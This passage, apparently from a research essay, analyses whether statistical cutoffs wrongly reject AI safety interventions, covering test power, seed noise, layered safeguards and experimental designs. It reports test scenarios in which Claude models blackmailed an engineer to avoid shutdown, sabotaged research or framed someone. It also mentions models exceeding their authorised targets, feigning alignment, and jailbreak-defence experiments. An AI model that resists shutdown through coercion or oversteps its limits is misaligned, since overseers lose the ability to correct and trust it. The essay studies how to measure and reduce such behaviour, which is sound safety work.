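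The error bars reflect only the variation across eight prompt wordings. Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, and Tice and colleagues did not have enough compute to repeat any with a new seed. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points, the 14-point gain from filtering would be only two standard errors. The standard deviation would have to be nearly 13 points for the 36-point gain from positive examples to shrink to two standard errors.

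With gains this large, both methods would probably pass an improvement cutoff, but a capability check could easily reject the better one, which uses positive examples. It lowered the general score, an average over seven benchmarks, by 4 points, so a 3-point limit on losses would have rejected it. Without repeat seeds, it is unclear how much of the loss was noise. This rejection is also hypothetical, since the researchers set no limit and consider the loss minor.

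A version that needs less compute would have passed the cutoff. When the team added the positive examples only at the end, in 1 billion extra tokens of training, the general score fell by 2 points. After the usual chat training, that model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on positive examples throughout. Because this version starts from an existing model, a team could repeat it with several seeds before deciding whether to keep it.

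The timing of the test also matters. The team trained a fourth model on extra stories about misaligned AI. Before chat training, it had the highest misalignment rate on the main scenarios, at 51%, but afterwards it behaved better than the unfiltered model. A developer who chose pretraining data using only the earlier results would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Positive examples still helped after chat training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them had a misalignment rate of 9%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

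These results all come from two-option questions and one model size. The researchers also report that their method failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what a cutoff on a single safety test would favour. In fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted to correct this without merely teaching Claude to pass the test.

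They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | 3% |
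| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. A rule based on these scenarios alone could distinguish the last two rows only by the amount of data. But on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no improvement.

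The advice data could easily have failed an early trial. One step in making it was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only 3 points lower than with no added data. A team that started with the unrevised answers and required a 5-point improvement would have dropped the advice data and kept the first set of test-like dilemmas, which gave a 7-point improvement. This case is hypothetical, reconstructed from an experiment in which the researchers removed one step at a time.

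They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the material was about blackmail. The starting model and the measure were different, so this result can't go in the same table. But a rule requiring less than 5% misbehaviour on the narrow test would have rejected the documents and stories and accepted the best test-like data. In a smaller Claude model, the constitution documents also improved results on a version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

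Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. For later models, Anthropic relied on the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues state no minimum gain for any of these decisions, and they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale, since most of their experiments used two model sizes.

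The blackmail test can no longer guide such choices. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the study, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. A new safety method would therefore show no gain on the test and fail any positive cutoff, even if it prevented serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

The study also describes a change that survived despite its modest benefit. Anthropic's existing safety exercises were mostly plain conversations containing a harmful request. The researchers added descriptions of software tools, which Claude never needed, and more varied background instructions. Scores on the three scenarios then improved faster during training, by a margin they call small but significant. They list the benefit of varied training data among the findings behind most of the changes to safety training between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

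## Whether cutoffs remove safety interventions more often than capability improvements

Some researchers' safety methods could have failed a cutoff for reasons particular to each method, but a more general argument is that cutoffs drop useful safety interventions more often than useful capability improvements. On this view, safety interventions have smaller effects, tests measure those effects with more noise, and small models misbehave too rarely to show an improvement. Safety interventions must also pass a capability check. Because small safety gains add up, losing many of them could leave a model much less safe.

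Nobody seems to have published how many useful changes laboratories drop in safety and in capabilities, so the argument depends on its premises, which hold much better for rare failures than for common ones.

### The size of safety effects

Many safety effects are large. For example, Kutasov and colleagues used one dataset to reduce Claude's misbehaviour from 22% to 3%. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single change.

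Some effects in the same work were modest. When Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories of AI systems behaving well to their other training documents, misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A factor of 1.3 would reduce a 20% rate to about 15%.

Capability gains are often small too. A 1.1× training speedup lowers the loss by only about half a percent. The units of the cutoff matter more than any general difference in size between safety and capability improvements. If a model misbehaves in 2% of trials, even a perfect fix lowers that rate by 2 percentage points, which misses a 3-point cutoff. A cutoff on the proportional reduction would avoid this, but applying it would still take far more data for rare failures than for common ones.

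### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose an intervention lowers a failure rate from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the two-sided 5% level, a team needs about

7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials of each version.

| Failure rate before | Trials to detect a 20% reduction | Trials to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,440 | 200 |
| 2% | 17,300 | 2,300 |
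| 0.2% | 176,000 | 23,500 |

Public safety tests are much smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that each of eight such tests had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the tests had adequate power.

These calculations treat prompts as independent, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template produces m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many trials. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 17,300 to about 33,000.

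Asking the same prompts again is a poor substitute for adding new ones. In *Phantom Gains*, a test with ten prompts suggested that a model's refusal rate fell by 10 points as it trained on its own output, but the fall disappeared with 50 prompts. Even the larger test, with four answers to each prompt, could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 11 points, and the researchers concluded that they needed more prompts rather than more answers. Answers to the same prompt also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 14.3% of 876 prompts fell below its threshold for consistent verdicts across random seeds and temperatures (settings that control how random the answers are).

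Random variation between training runs can make the problem worse. Suppose the failure rate averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, which is more than the 0.4-point improvement from 2% to 1.6%. With one run of each version, the team would detect the improvement only about 16% of the time, even with unlimited prompts. It would need about nine runs of each to detect the improvement reliably.

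Improvements are easier to detect in training loss than in pass/fail tests, because every token provides a number. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over 10 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.001, though correlation between neighbouring tokens raises this somewhat. A 1.1× speedup lowers the loss by about 0.014, well above this error, so the main obstacle is seed noise. But many capability gains don't show up in the loss, and a 30-question mathematics test is noisier than a safety test with thousands of trials and a 20% failure rate.

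Safety teams can also reduce the noise by testing both versions on the same prompts. If the new version fails only where the old one did, about 2,000 prompts would be enough to detect the fall in failure rate from 2% to 1.6%. Random variation in the answers makes complete overlap unlikely, but partial overlap still helps.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives harmful answers using fewer sampled answers per prompt. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method does not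 reduce the number of different prompts a team needs.

### Failures that the test does not show

If the baseline never fails during a test, no intervention can show an improvement. By Kaur's calculation, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test. If it gave none, every safety intervention compared with it on that test would fail any cutoff above zero.

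The number of answers sampled per request also affects whether a test can detect a safety improvement. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A safety method that prevented most of those rare harmful answers would have had almost no measurable effect in the single-answer test.

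A developer can try to forecast failures it hasn't seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad behaviour, then used the highest of those probabilities to predict the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many queries. A team could compare such forecasts for two versions of a model even if neither had failed yet.

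Model size adds to the difficulty because some safety methods have nothing to correct in a small model. In a study of automated safety research, Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%. This left methods room to improve the score but excluded failures that were too rare in small models. If a harder test raises the failure rate from 2% to 20%, a team needs about a twelfth as many trials to detect the same proportional reduction, though a result from extreme scenarios may not hold in ordinary use.

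### Two checks in a row

A safety intervention often has to improve safety and also pass a capability check. If the chances of passing the two are p₁ and p₂, the chance of passing both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula for two safeguards that face the same attack, but it applies to any two pass/fail events.

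Suppose a safety intervention's true gain is exactly at the cutoff, so it passes the safety check half the time. It also lowers capability by 0.3 points, and the team rejects any change with a measured capability loss above 1 point. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the intervention passes the capability check about 80% of the time. If the two pass/fail outcomes are independent, it passes both checks 40% of the time. That rises to 50% if their correlation is 0.5 and falls to 30% if it is −0.5, which are the highest and lowest correlations possible at these pass rates.

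A training run that goes unusually well can raise both scores, making the correlation positive. Across a pool of methods, however, the ones that change the model most may improve safety most and do the most damage. In jailbreak experiments by Chen and colleagues, 405 of 453 trained methods passed the checks on capability and excessive refusal. When the agents optimised for the StrongREJECT benchmark, methods that failed the refusal check closed 95% of the safety gap, while those that passed closed 43%. Rejecting the methods that failed was mostly right, because a model that refuses nearly everything is not useful.

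More checks mean more chances for a harmless method to fail. When Chen and colleagues used agents to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that significantly worsened any of ten safety problems, raised the rate of excessive refusal or made the model more aware of tests. If each of these 12 checks had an independent one-in-40 chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless method, about a quarter of harmless methods would fail at least one.

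Capability changes can also face a second check. For example, Hugging Face accepts a faster component only if it doesn't hurt performance too much. The next table compares a 1.1× speedup that faces only one check with two safety interventions that face two. It assumes a threshold of two standard errors, 2,000 trials of each version in the safety tests, and independent checks.

| Change | Effect, in standard errors | Passes the threshold | Passes both checks |
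|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× training speedup | 2.0 | 50% | no second check |
| Failure rate falls from 2% to 1.6% | 0.95 | 15% | 12% |
| Failure rate falls from 22% to 15% | 5.7 | over 99% | 80% |

The rare-failure intervention survives about a quarter as often as the speedup, while the common-failure intervention survives more often than the speedup. But the safety figures don't account for seed noise. If the 22% rate varied by 3 points between training runs, the common-failure intervention would pass the threshold only about a third of the time.

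Automated research could add another bias. If an AI agent did safety research less well than capabilities research, the safety methods it produced would show smaller gains than they could have.

### Whether small reductions add up

Ten interventions might each cut a risk by 20% when tested alone. If their effects are independent, using all ten leaves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original risk. If they all prevent the same failures, 80% remains. In an intermediate case, half of the failures can't be prevented by any of the interventions, and each intervention independently prevents 40% of the other half, so about 50% of the risk remains.

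| Relation between the interventions | Risk left with all ten | Risk left if a cutoff drops seven |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 51% |
| Half of failures out of reach | 50% | 61% |
| All prevent the same failures | 80% | 80% |

If the effects are independent, the cutoff makes the remaining risk almost five times as large. In the intermediate case it raises the risk by about a fifth, and if the effects overlap completely it makes no difference.

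Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. They concluded that RLHF, its variant with AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if a model learns early to feign good behaviour. The analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. It implies that a modest technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a stronger one that fails in the same situations as the others, which a team applying a cutoff can't see if it measures each technique alone.

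Some direct evidence comes from safeguards placed around a model. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six safeguards that each had a limited effect at best. Attacks succeeded about 74% of the time without protection and 65% of the time with the best single safeguard. Based on each safeguard's separate results, only 47% of attacks should have gotten past all six, but 57% did. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

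The side effects grew more than expected. The unprotected model refused 8% of harmless requests. Separate tests implied that all six safeguards together would raise this to 56%, but the actual rate was 82%, partly because the combination refused requests that no safeguard refused alone. The safeguards were filters and other protections around an older open model, so the numbers may differ for training methods or newer models. Even so, a team can't assume that benefits or side effects combine as separate tests suggest.

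Training methods may combine better. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from their constitution documents, ethical advice data and varied training environments "stack on top of each other". This suggests that each method still helps when the others are present, but not that their reductions multiply fully, as they would if the methods worked independently.

### The case for seeking large effects

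The safeguard experiments also support searching for a few strong measures. A seventh safeguard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% on its own. Five of the other six had no clear effect alone. A team with limited time would have done better to look for that safeguard than to refine the weaker ones. But 19% of attacks of a different kind got through, so even a very large effect needs testing under other conditions.

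Schulman's advice that a complicated method should bring a large gain also applies to safety work, where modest additions can accumulate without improving results much. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods became more complex over time for every safety problem. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mainly because both complexity and scores rose as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage, the relationship weakened or reversed.

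A cutoff is a poor way to screen out gains that disappear in later training or on other tests, because this can happen to large gains as well as modest ones. In Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark jailbreak experiments, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the benchmark, but the winning methods hardly helped on the others. The gains from Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether gains from their own methods would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

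The most serious objection to a lax rule is that it can create false confidence. A team that adopts ten measures and credits each with a 20% reduction will believe that 11% of the risk remains. If seven of them do nothing, at least 51% actually remains. Some measures can also hide a problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases that resemble the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

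This objection applies more to claims about safety than to adopting safety measures. A team can adopt a measure with little downside on modest evidence while still requiring strong evidence from the finished model before releasing it. Kaur shows how to set that standard. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, the evidence must favour safety by 100 to 1. The model must pass 915 independent prompts without a failure to favour a 0.5% failure rate over 1% by that much, and about 9,200 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%.

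### Testing designs that keep modest effects

A team can test a bundle of interventions before judging each one. If ten independent 20% reductions lower a failure rate from 2% to 0.21%, the team needs about 540 trials of each version to detect the improvement, compared with 17,300 for one intervention. In the intermediate case above, where the rate falls to 1%, the team needs about 2,300.

The drawback is that the team will struggle to tell which parts matter by removing them. Removing one of the ten would raise the failure rate from 0.21% to 0.27%, and detecting that would take about 131,000 trials of each version. Removal tests can therefore identify only the most important parts. When Kutasov and colleagues removed steps from the production of their ethical advice data, the step that rewrote the answers clearly mattered. Removing the step that rewrote the prompts raised misbehaviour only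 from about 1% to 2%, which was within the error bars. Such a step may be useless, so it makes sense to drop the most expensive uncertain parts first.

Testing changes as a bundle can also reveal parts that work only together. *REINS* (2026) combines two changes to a model's internal activity. One reduced harmful answers but often did not replace them with clear refusals, while the other increased refusals but left many harmful answers. Only the combination produced few harmful answers and many refusals, although it also reduced the model's usefulness the most. A team that required each change to succeed alone would have dropped both.

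A factorial experiment, like the one in ISIS-2, can also cover many interventions at once. Ten interventions have 1,024 possible combinations, but a standard Plackett–Burman design needs only 12 runs, with each intervention present in six. If results have a standard deviation of s across seeds, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.58s. Testing each intervention once against a single baseline takes 11 runs and has a standard error of 1.41s, and matching the precision of the 12-run design this way would take 66 runs. However, in the 12-run design, an interaction between two interventions can look like the effect of a third. If the team suspects strong interactions, as in *REINS*, it should test the important combinations in full.

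Pooling uses results the team already has. If an intervention's true effect is one standard error in a single test, it passes a threshold of two standard errors only 16% of the time. Averaging five independent tests raises that to 59%. The team has to keep its failed results and decide in advance which tests belong together. It also has to assume the effect is similar across them, which is risky for interventions that depend on model size. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled three repeats into one test because picking the smallest of three p-values would have made false positives about three times as likely.

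For the capability check, a team can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept, and require the data to rule out a larger one. *SafeStart* (2026) applies such a rule to safety. It studies language models that run faster by using fewer of their internal components, which can make them less safe. Its fix for this problem passes if the upper end of a 90% interval for the increase in harmful answers is below 3 points.

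A margin prevents noise from hiding a large loss, but it requires more data. Suppose safety training has no average effect on a model's capability but changes whether its answer is right on a fifth of the questions. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss, the team must test both versions of the model on about 1,400 questions. With only 200, the harmless method would pass 24% of the time. A 1-point margin would require about 12,400 questions. A small team may have to accept a wider margin or reject many harmless methods.

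A team can use a lenient rule for screening and confirm the survivors on fresh data. Suppose it has 100 interventions, of which 20 lower a failure rate from 2% to 1.6% and 80 do nothing. It screens each with 2,000 trials and keeps any with a measured improvement. About 17 useful interventions and 40 useless ones survive. It then runs 17,300 fresh trials of each survivor and of the baseline, and keeps only interventions with a significant improvement at the 5% level. About 13 useful interventions and one useless one remain.

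Giving all 100 interventions the larger test immediately would select about 16 useful ones and two useless ones, but would take nearly 50% more trials than screening first. Screening therefore avoids many trials but loses about three useful interventions. Confirmation also requires training new models, and for large models those training runs may be the biggest expense.
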